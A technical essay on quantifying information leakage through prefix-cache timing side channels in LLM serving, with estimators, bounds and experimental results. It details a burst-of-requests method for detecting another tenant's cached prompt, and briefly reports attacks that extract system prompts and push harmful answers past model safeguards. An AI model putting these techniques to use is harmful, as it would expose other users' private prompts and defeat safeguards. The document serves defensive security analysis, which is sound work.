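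Yan and Zhang's own experiments show how large the gap can be. They ran the Early Bird attack against an unprotected server with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The attack searched a pool of 467 candidate tokens by testing them one at a time. It succeeded within 100 requests in 21.6% of cases, almost exactly the share of the pool that 100 requests can cover. With a budget large enough for the whole pool, it succeeded in 92.4%. If all the candidates are equally likely, the theorem with *C* at 1 bit requires only eight requests for that success rate.

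Errors add more work when there are many candidates. Sun and Xiao's attack on a busy engine gave one false alarm in 782 trials. But if one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, the chance that a positive answer is right could be as little as 14%, given the confidence limits on the attack's error rates. Bob would have to check his positives again after his own probes had left the cache.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations*, describe an extreme case of a loose capacity bound. They simulated noisy measurements of a chip protected by masking, which combines each secret-dependent value with a fresh random number and processes the two parts separately. Most of the information in the measurements was about the random numbers, not the key. The capacity bound therefore grew with every measurement, although the key byte under attack holds only 8 bits.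 Cheng and colleagues call this bound useless for masked devices, and they obtained a much tighter one by using a million random draws to estimate only the information about the secret-dependent value.

The low minimum is conservative for a provider. Eighteen requests is a valid lower limit even if every known attack needs thousands, but it is a poor guide to how difficult an attack will be. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) makes the same point about Fano's inequality, which limits the best possible attacker but cannot predict how well an actual attack performs.

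### What the limit per request has to cover

Setting *C* too low is a more dangerous mistake, because a real attacker may then need fewer requests than the theorem's minimum. The mistake is easy to make because *C* must cover everything Bob observes. Yan and Zhang apply their theorem to the timing of the probe's own reply, and their threat model excludes leaks through token counts. On a service whose usage report can carry 10 bits per request, the minimum for the 20-bit secret is two requests instead of 18.

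The timing of other requests also leaks information. For a 16-token hit on an idle engine, Sun and Xiao measured an advantage of 0.07 from the probe's own delay and 0.987 from the requests queued behind it. Because capacity cannot exceed the best possible advantage, a provider that mistook 0.07 for that maximum would set *C* at 0.07 bits and conclude that Bob needs at least 251 probes. With *C* at 0.987 bits, the minimum is again 18.

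If one reading of the signal takes several requests, *k* counts groups of requests rather than single ones. On a busy engine, Sun and Xiao needed 20 requests for one reading of a 4,096-token text and 176 for a 256-token text. Eighteen readings would take between 360 and 3,168 requests, which matters to a provider that relies on rate limits. The provider also has to count requests across all of Bob's accounts.

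### An experiment with models' own answers

In *Bits Leaked per Query* (NeurIPS 2025), Kaneko and Baldwin tested whether the number of requests an attack needs is actually inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals. They studied leakage through a model's own answers, not between tenants. Their attacker tried to extract a hidden system prompt, get a harmful answer past the model's safeguards, or recover text that the researchers had made the model forget.

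Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. The attacker always saw the model's answer and, in some settings, also saw its written reasoning, its numerical scores for possible tokens (logits), or both. They estimated the information *I* that one reply carried about the attacker's target, and counted the requests *N* until the attack succeeded, up to 2,000.

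If *N* is inversely proportional to *I*, plotting their logarithms gives a line with a slope of −1. For attacks that used earlier replies to improve the next request, the fitted slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that rephrased their requests without using the replies, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so more revealing replies did little to reduce the number of requests needed. Kaneko and Baldwin report that an attack took about a thousand requests when the attacker saw only answers, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

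These results support the inverse relationship, as expected from the chain rule, but not the paper's exact formula, which requires at least log<sub>2</sub>(1/*e*) / *I* requests for an error rate of *e*. If a single reply reveals a yes/no secret with certainty, *I* is 1 bit and one request is enough, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven for an error rate of 1%. Fano's inequality correctly gives one, since the attacker needs only 1 − *h*(0.01) = 0.92 bits.

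The estimates of *I* also call for caution because they may be too low. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to find them, using three methods that can only approach the true information from below. A provider that divided by such an estimate to set a request limit could allow more requests than are safe.

### From yes/no tests to guesses

A provider may know only how well Bob can tell whether one given text is in the cache. If his advantage from one test is at most *d* and he repeats it *R* times with independent results, Yan and Zhang show that his combined advantage is at most

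1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*R*</sup>

With *d* at 0.1, ten repetitions give an advantage of at most 0.65. A channel that reveals the answer with certainty one time in ten reaches this limit. If each reply is instead wrong 45% of the time, whichever answer is true, *d* is again 0.1, but ten repetitions give an advantage of only 0.24. With a prefix cache, Bob also has to wait between repetitions until his own entry disappears and Alice sends the text again.

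Sun and Xiao avoid counting requests because their limit ε covers all the probes that Bob's accounts can send while the content stays in the cache. Their proposition, used earlier to bound Bob's chance of guessing among 1,000 texts, also covers secrets spread over several parts of a prompt.

Let the candidates have equal length and differ in at most *n* segments, each made up of whole cache blocks. To get from one candidate to another, replace the first differing segment with fresh random text, and then replace the random text with the other candidate's segment. Each replacement turns a text that Bob could test for into one that nobody else has, or the reverse, so it changes the distribution of what he sees by at most ε. After at most 2*n* replacements the first candidate has become the second. Bob's observations under any two candidates therefore differ by at most

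*T* = 2*n*ε

in total variation distance. Without any observation, he would name the likeliest candidate and be right with probability μ. The differences in what he sees can help him in at most a fraction *T* of the remaining cases, so *T* takes the place of 2ε in the earlier limit on his guesses:

μ + (1 − μ) × *T*

For the 20-bit secret with ε at 0.01, the limit is 2% if the secret lies in one segment and 8% if it is spread over four. With 50 segments, *T* reaches 1 and the limit rules nothing out. Sun and Xiao's stricter definition of security avoids this problem by replacing all of Alice's shared texts at once, which keeps *T* at 2ε for any number of segments.

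The proposition does not cover services with a content filter, a semantic cache or a router that chooses machines by the text of the prompt, because each could react to differences that a test of the prefix cache does not measure. The limit is also of no use on an unprotected engine, where an advantage of 0.98 puts *T* well above 1.

A successful yes/no test also doesn't mean that Bob can extract an unknown text, since Alice's blocks would have to stay in the cache through many probes. But the tests can be enough to identify the text when there are only a few candidates. Sun and Xiao had a victim ask questions of a program that looked up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and added them to the prompt. Their attacker knew when the victim asked, and had to say which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle engine and 85% of the time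 on one running at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

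## Estimating leakage from a limited number of measurements

The formulas so far need the probability of every observation for every secret, and nobody knows these probabilities for a real service. A tester can only run the service many times with known secrets, record what Bob would see, and estimate the leakage from the record. Chance differences in the record can look like a small leak or hide a real one.

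### Counting finds leakage where there is none

The simplest method is to count. Suppose a tester sends 500 probes, half of them for cached texts, and sorts the replies by delay.

| | Under 90 ms | 90 ms or more |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the cache | 240 | 10 |
| Text not in the cache | 10 | 240 |

Let *n*(*x*, *y*) be the number of trials with secret *x* and observation *y*, *n*(*x*) and *n*(*y*) the totals of the rows and columns, and *N* the number of all trials. Using shares of the trials in place of probabilities gives the estimate

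*Î* = Σ (*n*(*x*, *y*) / *N*) log<sub>2</sub> [*N* *n*(*x*, *y*) / (*n*(*x*) *n*(*y*))]

which is 0.76 bits per probe for this table.

Counting works well for a leak this strong, but not when there is little or no leak. The estimate can never be negative, so chance differences between the rows can only push it up. Suppose the replies are fast or slow at random, whatever the secret, and the tester makes only two trials with each of two secrets. In 6 cases out of 16 the rows agree and the estimate is correctly zero. In 8 cases it is 0.31 bits, and in 2 it is a full bit. The average is 0.28 bits, although nothing leaks. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain the general reason in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. Mutual information is not a linear function of the probabilities, so even if the estimated probabilities are right on average, the mutual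 information calculated from them is not.

In larger samples without a leak, the average estimate is about

(|*X*| − 1)(|*Y*| − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits

where |*X*| is the number of secrets and |*Y*| the number of different observations. This follows from a standard result in statistics: if the secret has no effect, 2*N* ln 2 times the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (|*X*| − 1)(|*Y*| − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

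With 2 secrets, 50 latency bins and 500 samples, the bias is 49/693, or 0.07 bits. A channel with an advantage of 0.1 and symmetric errors leaks only 0.007 bits, a tenth of the bias. The tester can subtract the expected bias, but the estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.014 bits across experiments, twice the leak. Reducing the bias to 0.001 bits would take about 35,000 samples.

### The width of the bins

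The tester has to choose how wide to make the latency bins. Narrower bins increase the bias of the estimate. If the bins are so narrow that no two replies share one, each observation occurs with only one secret, and the leakage estimated from the counts is the largest possible, 1 bit for a yes/no secret, even for random data.

Wide bins reduce the bias but can hide a leak. Merging two bins never increases the true mutual information and may reduce it to zero. In Addagada's measurements, hits took 33 milliseconds and misses took 150, so a tester with a single boundary at 200 milliseconds would see no difference between them.

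Suppose a channel has an advantage of 0.1, and all its information lies in whether a reply is faster or slower than some threshold. With 500 samples and a 5% rate of false alarms, a tester will detect the leak about 60% of the time using two bins divided at that threshold, but about 13% of the time using 50 equally filled bins. The tester has to know the threshold beforehand, though, because trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the best one brings the bias back.

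Ge and colleagues used kernel density estimation instead of bins to measure leakage between programs on the seL4 operating system. This method replaces each measured time with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps into one curve for each secret. They objected that counting ignores the numerical order of the values. If one secret produces many unusually long delays, each of a slightly different length, counting treats them like the same number of delays scattered at random, and the tester might miss the leak. However, the tester still has to choose the width of the bumps, which has much the same effect as the width of the bins.

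### Shuffling the labels

A tester can measure the bias instead of calculating it from a formula. The best-known program for this is leakiEst, which Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic (2013) presented in *A tool for estimating information leakage* and used on electronic passports and the anonymity network Tor. It estimates leakage from a record of secrets and outputs, then tests whether the estimate is evidence of a leak. According to the *User Manual for leakiEst v.1.4*, it can estimate both min-entropy leakage and mutual information.

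Ge and colleagues test for leakage by keeping all the measured times but assigning them to the secrets at random. This breaks any connection between the two, so whatever leakage they then estimate is due to chance. They repeat this 100 times and use the mean and standard deviation of the estimates to derive a zero-leakage limit, *M*<sub>0</sub>, below which an estimate is compatible with no leakage at 95% confidence. If the estimate from the original data is above *M*<sub>0</sub>, they conclude that there is a leak. In the example with 50 bins and 500 samples, the estimates from shuffled data would average 0.07 bits and the limit would be about 0.096 bits.

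In one experiment, two programs took turns on a processor core and had separate parts of its cache, but both used the same copy of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. The sending program signaled by making one of three kinds of kernel request, or none, and the receiving program counted how often its own data had disappeared from the cache. From 255,790 samples, Ge and colleagues estimated a leakage of 0.79 bits per signal, or 395 bits per second. After they gave each program its own copy of the kernel, the estimate fell to 0.6 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per signal, still above the zero-leakage limit of 0.1 millibits.

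Strictly, 0.6 millibits is above the limit, so the test still indicates a leak. Ge and colleagues call the channel closed or negligible because they disregard anything below 1 millibit. This seems too simple to me, because the danger also depends on how fast the sender can signal. At 500 signals per second, 0.6 millibits each would leak 0.3 bits per second. The Orange Book would have accepted that rate, but it is enough to send a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes.

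The test also showed that one defense had failed. Ge and colleagues had divided the second-level cache of an Intel processor between the programs, but the estimate was still 50.5 millibits, above the limit of 3.7. They suspected the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it. With the data prefetcher off, the estimate fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the limit of 4.1 for that test.

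In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) applied the test to a RISC-V processor they could modify. They tried several ways of clearing its internal state whenever it switched between programs. For each method, they collected a million samples and randomly paired secrets with timings 1,000 times. The table gives their results for one version of the first-level data cache.

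| What the processor clears | Estimate in millibits | Zero-leakage limit in millibits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,629 | 0.5 |
| What software can clear with existing instructions | 1,165 | 0.5 |
| Caches and branch predictors (basic flush) | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| These and other components known to affect timing (full flush) | 248.4 | 10.0 |
| All internal state that programs do not need (full reset) | 21.9 | 27.8 |

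Only the full reset passes, although its estimate is twice that of the basic flush. The limit depends on the range and spread of the measured times, which differ between configurations, so an estimate is hard to interpret without its own limit. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) later cleared the state of a more complex processor in a similar way, and all three components they examined passed the test.

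### What a passed test leaves open

Ge and colleagues point out that samples can never prove that no leak exists. For example, Wistoff and colleagues measured a larger leak after the full flush than after the basic flush, although the full flush clears more. The cause was a channel that reappeared from time to time, depending on the hardware's starting state, so a tester who started from another state might have found nothing. Wistoff and colleagues also had not designed their attack for that channel, and they presume that an attack aimed at it would achieve a much higher capacity.

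A leak may also be too small for the sample. To detect a yes/no leak with symmetric errors 90% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, a tester with two well-chosen bins needs about

*N* ≈ 10.5 / *d*<sup>2</sup>

samples, where *d* is the advantage. That is 1,050 samples for an advantage of 0.1 and 105,000 for an advantage of 0.01. Wistoff and colleagues could run a million trials on their own processor. On a commercial service with a minimum of 1,024 tokens for caching, and a fresh text for every trial, the probes alone for 105,000 trials would contain more than 100 million tokens.

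A test is therefore more informative if the tester decides beforehand how small a leak it should be able to find. In *SILENT* (2025), a method for detecting timing leaks in software, the tester sets a detection threshold, and the method uses a small first sample to estimate how many measurements are needed. One trial used a known leak of about 20 processor cycles in an implementation of Kyber, an encryption method designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. From an initial 300 measurements, the method estimated that detecting a 20-cycle leak would take 785 measurements, and that detecting a 15-cycle leak would take more. If such a test finds nothing, the tester has evidence against leaks of the assumed size in the measured output, but not against smaller ones.

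### Large secrets and the log *N* limit

Large leaks cause a different problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that take *N* samples and return a number that is, with 99% confidence, no higher than the true mutual information. If a method keeps this promise for every possible distribution, then for samples of at least 50 its result is, with a probability of at least 96%, no higher than

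2 ln *N* + 5

in natural units, or nats, each worth 1.44 bits. With a million samples, this is 47 bits. To certify a leak of 256 bits, a tester would need about 10<sup>37</sup> samples. As *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) puts a similar result, the sample has to grow exponentially with the mutual information.

The proof uses the birthday paradox. Suppose a service leaks its customers' whole keys, and a tester sees a million different keys in a million trials. The keys could be drawn from all 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities or from a list of only 10<sup>14</sup>, and the tester could not reliably tell which, because a million draws from the list would contain a repetition less than 1% of the time. If the keys did come from the list, each would have an entropy of only about 47 bits, and the service could not leak more than that. A method that must never overestimate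 the leakage therefore has to allow for the possibility of such a list.

The limit matters little when testing for cache hits, because the secret is a yes or no and the leakage cannot exceed 1 bit. It also applies only if the tester knows nothing about the distribution. A tester who generates the keys knows that all 2<sup>256</sup> are equally likely. If an attack then recovers the right key in all of 1,000 trials, its error rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and Fano's inequality implies a leakage of at least 255 bits. The limit therefore matters mainly when measuring leakage from real customer data, whose distribution nobody knows.

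### Neural estimators

Much of the work since 2018 on estimating mutual information uses neural networks, because counting fails when each observation consists of many numbers. If Bob records the arrival times of eight tokens and the tester sorts each time into one of ten bins, there are 100 million possible observations.

The method called MINE trains a network to compute a score *f*(*x*, *y*) for a secret and an observation, and makes

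E<sub>joint</sub>[*f*] − ln E<sub>indep</sub>[*e*<sup>*f*</sup>]

as large as possible. The first average is over pairs from the same trial and the second over pairs from different trials. With exact averages, this expression never exceeds the mutual information, and the best score makes the two equal.

In practice the averages are computed from samples, and McAllester and Stratos show why this is a problem for the second one. Suppose *f* lies between 0 and *F*. The estimate reaches its maximum, *F*, when every real pair scores *F* and every mixed pair in the sample scores 0. But a kind of mixed pair that occurs with probability 1/*N* is absent from *N* samples at least a quarter of the time. If such pairs score *F*, the true second average is at least *e*<sup>*F*</sup>/*N*, so the true value of the expression is at most *F* − (*F* − ln *N*) = ln *N*. An estimator that guarantees a lower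 bound has to allow for pairs missing from the sample. The MINE paper gave a proof that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in it.

InfoNCE, another common method, trains a network to pick the real partner of an observation from a batch of candidates, so its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With batches of 128, Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the estimate levelled off at about 7 bits even when the true value was higher.

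An ordinary classifier can also be used to estimate leakage. In *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) train one to predict the secret from the observation and calculate its log-loss, the average of −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it assigned to the true secret. Subtracting the log-loss from the entropy of the secret gives an estimate of the leakage. On new data, the expected log-loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the observation, so apart from sampling error this estimate can only be too low. Gupta and colleagues report that a calibrated version effectively detected leaks in timing data from servers that use the encryption library OpenSSL.

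They also propose estimating leakage from the classifier's error rate alone, by taking the midpoint of the range of leakage possible at that error rate. This is risky for weak leaks. At an advantage of 0.1, the range runs from 0.007 to 0.1 bits, so the midpoint would be about seven times the true leakage for a channel with symmetric errors.

#### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of estimators on artificial and image data with known mutual information. None was best in every case. Nearest-neighbor methods, which use the distances between samples, were more accurate than MINE and InfoNCE in low dimensions, especially when the mutual information was high, and they took less time and memory. MINE and related methods stayed accurate with as few as 500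 samples when the mutual information was low, but could not estimate high values. A method based on diffusion models, which learn to generate data like the sample, worked best for high values and many dimensions, but it needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when it had too few.

An estimator that underestimates leakage makes a leaking service look safe, while one that overestimates it leads to unnecessary work.

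Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic about neural methods, provided that the connection between the two sides depends on only a few underlying quantities, however many numbers the tester records. In their artificial tests, they obtained reliable estimates from 256 samples of 500-dimensional data. They also provide a check that most neural estimators lack, in which the tester repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller parts of the data. If the result changes with sample size, the tester can extrapolate to correct for the trend or, if that fails, reject the estimate.

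For a single latency and a yes/no secret, these comparisons give no reason to use a neural network. A neural network might help if the tester records hundreds of token times. In Sun and Xiao's experiments, a cache hit moved all requests behind the probe forward by about the same amount, which is the kind of simple structure that Abdelaleem and colleagues require.

### Estimating the chance of a correct guess

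If the concern is whether Bob can guess Alice's secret in one try, a tester can estimate his error rate directly. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate any guesser could achieve, and the tester can calculate min-entropy leakage from it.

The counting method guesses the secret that occurred most often with a given observation. If the observation has never occurred before, the method guesses the most likely secret overall. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) uses a nearest-neighbor rule instead. For a latency of 41.3 milliseconds, the rule finds the closest latency in the record, perhaps 41.2, and guesses the secret that produced it. A variant takes a vote among several neighbors and uses more neighbors as the record grows. The error rate on new trials is an estimate of the Bayes risk.

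The table shows how many examples the estimates needed to converge in four of the artificial systems that Cherubin and colleagues tried. The first two systems have 100 secrets and the last has 2.

| System | Possible outputs | Counting | Nearest neighbor | Vote among neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs usually come from the same secret | 10,000 | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| Outputs assigned at random | 100 | 10,070 | 10,070 | 10,070 |
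| Same as the first row, with much more noise | 10,000 | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| Designed to mislead the neighbor rule | 10,000 | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

In the first system, the nearest-neighbor rule needed about a hundredth as many examples as counting. The rule often suits latencies because close values, such as 41.2 and 41.3 milliseconds, usually have the same cause. But if a service leaked a bit through whether the delay was an odd or an even number of microseconds, the closest different latency would always suggest the wrong answer.

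Cherubin and colleagues relate this to the no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning. Averaged over all possible distributions, no rule does better than random guessing on new observations. With enough data, counting and the vote among neighbors approach the Bayes risk, but there is no guarantee of how close any rule will be after a given number of examples. They therefore recommend running several rules and keeping the one that converges fastest. This is sensible, but an estimate that has stopped changing may still be wrong, because Bob may have a rule that finds a pattern all the others miss.

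### Rare inputs and maximal leakage

Maximal leakage is even harder to estimate, because an input that customers almost never send counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a service responds to all prompts alike, except for one kind that always causes a distinctive delay. This kind makes up one request in 10 million (an invented figure), yet it raises the maximal leakage from 0 to 1 bit. A tester who records a million ordinary requests has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would estimate that nothing leaks. Mutual information is much less sensitive to rare inputs, and here it is about 0.0000025 bits.

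Issa and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. Let θ be the smallest probability of any input that can occur. The number of samples necessary for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to

|*Y*| / (θ log |*Y*|)

so if θ could be arbitrarily small, no finite number is enough for every case. If the tester knows that θ is above some value, a number in proportion to |*Y*| log |*X*| / θ is sufficient. For two equally likely secrets and 50 latency bins, their exact formula gives about 143,000 samples for an estimate that is within 0.14 bits of the truth with 95% confidence. If the rarer secret occurs only once in a million requests, the figure rises to about 72 billion.

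A tester who chooses the inputs can send each one equally often, so that none is rare. But a language model accepts far too many different texts to test them all. The estimate then applies only to the texts tested, which may not include the exceptional prompt. Issa and colleagues conclude that designers should choose a mechanism simple enough to analyze mathematically over a complicated one that people only believe to be secure.

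### Capacity requires a search over inputs

Counting gives the mutual information for the input frequencies the tester used. To find the capacity, the tester has to search for the frequencies that maximize the mutual information, usually with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The seL4 researchers included this algorithm in the programs they published as Trustworthy Systems' *Channel Matrix Construction and Analysis Tools*.

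The algorithm starts with equal frequencies *p*(*x*) and calculates for each input

*D*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*|*x*) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*y*|*x*) / *p*(*y*)]

which measures how much the observations for that input differ from the overall mix. It then multiplies each *p*(*x*) by 2<sup>*D*(*x*)</sup>, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and starts again. Inputs that stand out thus become more frequent. In every round, the capacity lies between the current mutual information and the largest *D*(*x*), so the tester knows when to stop.

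In the earlier example, the cache loses half its entries before Bob can probe for them. If 0s and 1s are equally frequent, *D* is 0.415 for a 0 and 0.208 for a 1, and the mutual information is 0.311 bits. The next two rounds lower the share of 1s from 50% to 46.4% and then to 44.1%. The share approaches 40%, where *D* is 0.322 for both symbols, so the capacity is 0.322 bits.

When the probabilities are measured, the search adds to the bias. The algorithm gives more weight to inputs that seem to stand out by chance, so the estimated capacity is never lower than the estimated mutual information and is usually higher. To get a zero-leakage limit for capacity, a tester has to repeat the search for every shuffled table.

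Ge and colleagues used mutual information with equally frequent inputs partly because an average is easier to estimate reliably than a maximum. In principle, this measure works as well as capacity for deciding whether the tested inputs form a channel. If the true mutual information is zero when every input has a positive frequency, all the inputs produce the same distribution of observations, so the capacity is also zero.

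## Why a measured leak is not an upper bound

With enough samples, a tester can accurately estimate how much one kind of observation revealed under the test conditions, but an attacker may wait for different conditions or observe something else. Two 2026 studies tried to detect cache hits on busy vLLM servers and got nearly opposite results, mainly because they measured different signals.

### Seven experiments on a live server

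Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, asked how well an attacker can recognize a cache hit from the reply to a probe while other people use the server. The main server ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one NVIDIA GB10 processor and served real users throughout. Programs called workers sent extra requests, so "no workers" means ordinary traffic, not an idle machine.

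The first probe in each pair used a new text, and the second used the same text once it was in the cache. The main result is the effect size, which is the difference between the two average delays divided by the standard deviation of the delays. If both delays are normally distributed with the same spread, an effect size of 0.78 corresponds to an advantage of 0.30, and 0.21 to an advantage of 0.08.

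| Experiment | Runs | What varied | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | No workers or four | 1.13, then 0.21 |
| 2 | 48 | 0, 2, 4 or 8 workers | 0.78, 0.21, 0.14, 0.08 |
| 3 | 36 | One or two workers, with short or long answers | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| 4 | 20 | Similar loads, with their overlap with the probes recorded | 0.50 without workers, 0.10 to 0.28 with them |
| 5 | 120 | Overlap, from 0% to 100% of the probe's duration | 0.30 at 0%, 0.02 at 40%, 0.14 at 100% |
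| 6 | 45 | Overlap of 0%, 40% and 100% in rotation | 0.25, 0.03, 0.07 |
| 7 | Small pilots | Other machines and engines | 3.42, then 0.51 for vLLM on two machines |

Most of the signal disappeared as soon as the first two workers started. The second experiment detected no further change with four or eight workers. The fifth experiment tested for a threshold at intermediate overlap and found no threshold, but the signal was weakest in the middle of the range. Without workers, a randomly chosen cached request was faster than a new one 65% of the time. This fell to 53% at about 60% overlap, then rose to 57% under continuous load.

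Irregular load may do more to hide a hit than steady load. Of the quantities Abu Bakar recorded, fluctuation in the number of simultaneous requests correlated most closely with a weak signal. A burst of traffic can slow one probe of a pair without affecting the other. The experiments did not record what the scheduler was doing, so they show only a correlation between fluctuating load and a weak signal.

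The effect also varied widely around its average. With one worker requesting short answers, the effect size in four runs of the fourth experiment averaged 0.12 but ranged from −0.91, where hits looked slower than misses, to 0.79. An attacker who could recognize when conditions were favorable would do much better than the average effect would allow.

In the seventh experiment, the signal also fell under load when vLLM split the model across two machines. In two pilots with SGLang it rose, from 0.07 to 0.19 on one GPU and from 0.36 to 0.47 on two, but both changes could easily be chance. SGLang also shared its GPUs with the production vLLM server, so the pilots had no quiet baseline. It is still unknown whether load weakens the signal on SGLang.

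Abu Bakar does not consider a server safe just because it is busy. An attacker can wait for traffic to fall or repeat the probe.

### A clearer signal in the same traffic

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao replayed the timing and lengths of real conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud on a vLLM engine. At a quarter and at half of the engine's capacity, the probe's own reply revealed almost nothing about a 1,024-token text, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. The advantage can be negative because a threshold fitted on some trials can do slightly worse than chance on others. In one run, a hit changed the median delay by 1 to 16 milliseconds, while the delays had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds.

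Under the same load, requests queued around the probe revealed the hit with an advantage of at least 0.98. A hit shortens the wait for each request behind it by the time it saved. On a busy engine, Bob cannot see this in the absolute delays, which depend on everyone's traffic, so he counts steps instead.

Bob sends a quick burst of short requests, then the probe, then more short requests. The engine returns the first tokens of all requests that finish in the same step together, so Bob can see where each step ends among his own requests. Suppose other customers' answers leave him 2,000 of the 2,048 tokens in each step, and each of his short requests has 176 tokens. From the first group, he learns that a step holds about 11 short requests. If the probe's 1,024 tokens are in the cache, steps continue to hold about 11 short requests after the probe. If the engine has to compute those tokens,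 they displace about six short requests, so the next step ends about six requests earlier in his list. Heavy traffic can delay the whole burst without changing which requests finish together.

The reading is reliable if nobody else's request enters the queue during the burst. At 2.27 other requests per second, about half of capacity, Bob can keep the burst clear of other requests 80% of the time by sending 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. Above roughly ten other requests per second on one engine, no burst is fast enough to stay clear that often. This threshold does not limit the attack, because most interruptions do no harm. In tests with light traffic and longer texts, the advantage was still between 0.50 and 1.00 when at most a fifth of the bursts were clear.

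The two studies used different hardware, models and traffic, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Their findings do not conflict, because both found that load can mask the probe's own reply, and only Sun and Xiao also read the other requests.

An operator who treats a measured leak as an upper bound could switch off a defense when customers still need it. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts the reuse of suspicious prefixes and lifts the restriction when timing seems uninformative. The operator first measures how much the delays of cache hits and misses overlap at each request rate and prompt length. The system then allows full reuse when the overlap for the current rate and average prompt length exceeds a chosen threshold.

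If the measurement is accurate, the overlap is exactly 1 minus the total variation distance, so at 90% overlap no rule applied to that delay can have an advantage above 0.1. This limit does not apply to what other requests reveal. It may not even apply to the probe's own reply, because Bob can test a text much longer than the average prompt. In Sun and Xiao's replay, the probe's own reply still gave an advantage of 0.79 to 0.97 for a 4,096-token text. They did not test the component itself, which is missing from the public code.

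### Several servers and a full cache

A service with many servers can make a single reading much weaker. If each of *N* servers has its own cache and requests go to them at random, Bob's probe reaches the one that holds Alice's text with probability 1/*N*. With *i* probes, the chance that at least one reaches it is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*i*</sup>

With 100 servers, the chance is 1% for one probe and 63% for 100 probes. Bob has to keep track of which servers he has already reached, because a second probe on the same server would hit the entry left by his first. Alice makes his task easier if she reuses the contract, because that can leave copies on several servers.

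Sun and Xiao tested two and four servers with two routing methods. One sent each request to the server with the longest matching prefix, and the other sent requests to the servers in turn. The table gives the advantage when each server runs at half capacity.

| Routing and attack | Servers | 1,024-token text | 4,096-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| By matching prefix | 2 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| By matching prefix | 4 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
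| In turn, one probe | 2 | 0.45 | not reported |
| In turn, one probe | 4 | 0.11 | not reported |
| In turn, one probe per server | 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| In turn, one probe per server | 4 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Routing by prefix gives customers more cache hits, but it also sends Bob's probe to the server that cached Alice's text. If requests go to each server in turn, a single probe will probably miss that server, but so will an honest customer who reuses a text. A tester who sent only one probe to the group of four servers would have measured a leak of 0.11, while sending one probe to each server roughly tripled that figure.

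A nearly full cache can also lower the measured leak. At three quarters of capacity on one server, the engine had often discarded Alice's text before Bob's probe arrived. This happened in 2% to 11% of trials when the cache was typically about half full, and in 26% to 32% when it was 94% full. Bob's advantage fell to as little as 0.66 because there was sometimes no cache hit left to detect. An analysis done after the experiment suggests that he could have avoided many of these failures, and raised his advantage to between 0.98 and 1.00, by probing only when his previous long request had finished quickly.

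The test itself can also push the text out. With a 70-billion-parameter model at half capacity, the attacker's bursts of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens overloaded the engine and displaced the text in 37% to 54% of trials, which lowered the advantage to about 0.45. An attacker who found a way to use fewer tokens might do better.

### What an upper bound would need

Bob also chooses the size and order of his requests, and the rule that turns his observations into an answer. Small changes in either can greatly change the measured leak. In Sun and Xiao's first run, nothing followed the last group of short requests, so the final step was sometimes too short to recognize. On an engine with no other traffic, the advantage for a 256-token text was only 0.50. Adding a long request at the end raised it to at least 0.98. The service had leaked just as much in the first run, but the attack had missed half of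 it.

An effect size can be zero even when the delay it describes leaks information. Suppose a hit always takes 50 milliseconds, and a miss takes either 40 or 60 with equal probability. The averages are the same, so the effect size is zero, but Bob can identify every hit. Two standard tools have a similar weakness. According to *SILENT*, they have little power to detect a difference between normal distributions with equal means and different variances.

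*Leakage Certification Revisited* (Bronchain, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "perceived information" for what an attacker can extract with an estimated, possibly wrong, model of the leak. Like Gupta and colleagues' classifier estimate, it is the entropy of the secret minus the model's expected log-loss, so it never exceeds the mutual information.

Suppose a probe gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever answer is true. It leaks 0.53 bits about an evenly distributed yes/no secret. A tester who believes the error rate is 1% puts too much trust in each answer and extracts only 0.32 bits.

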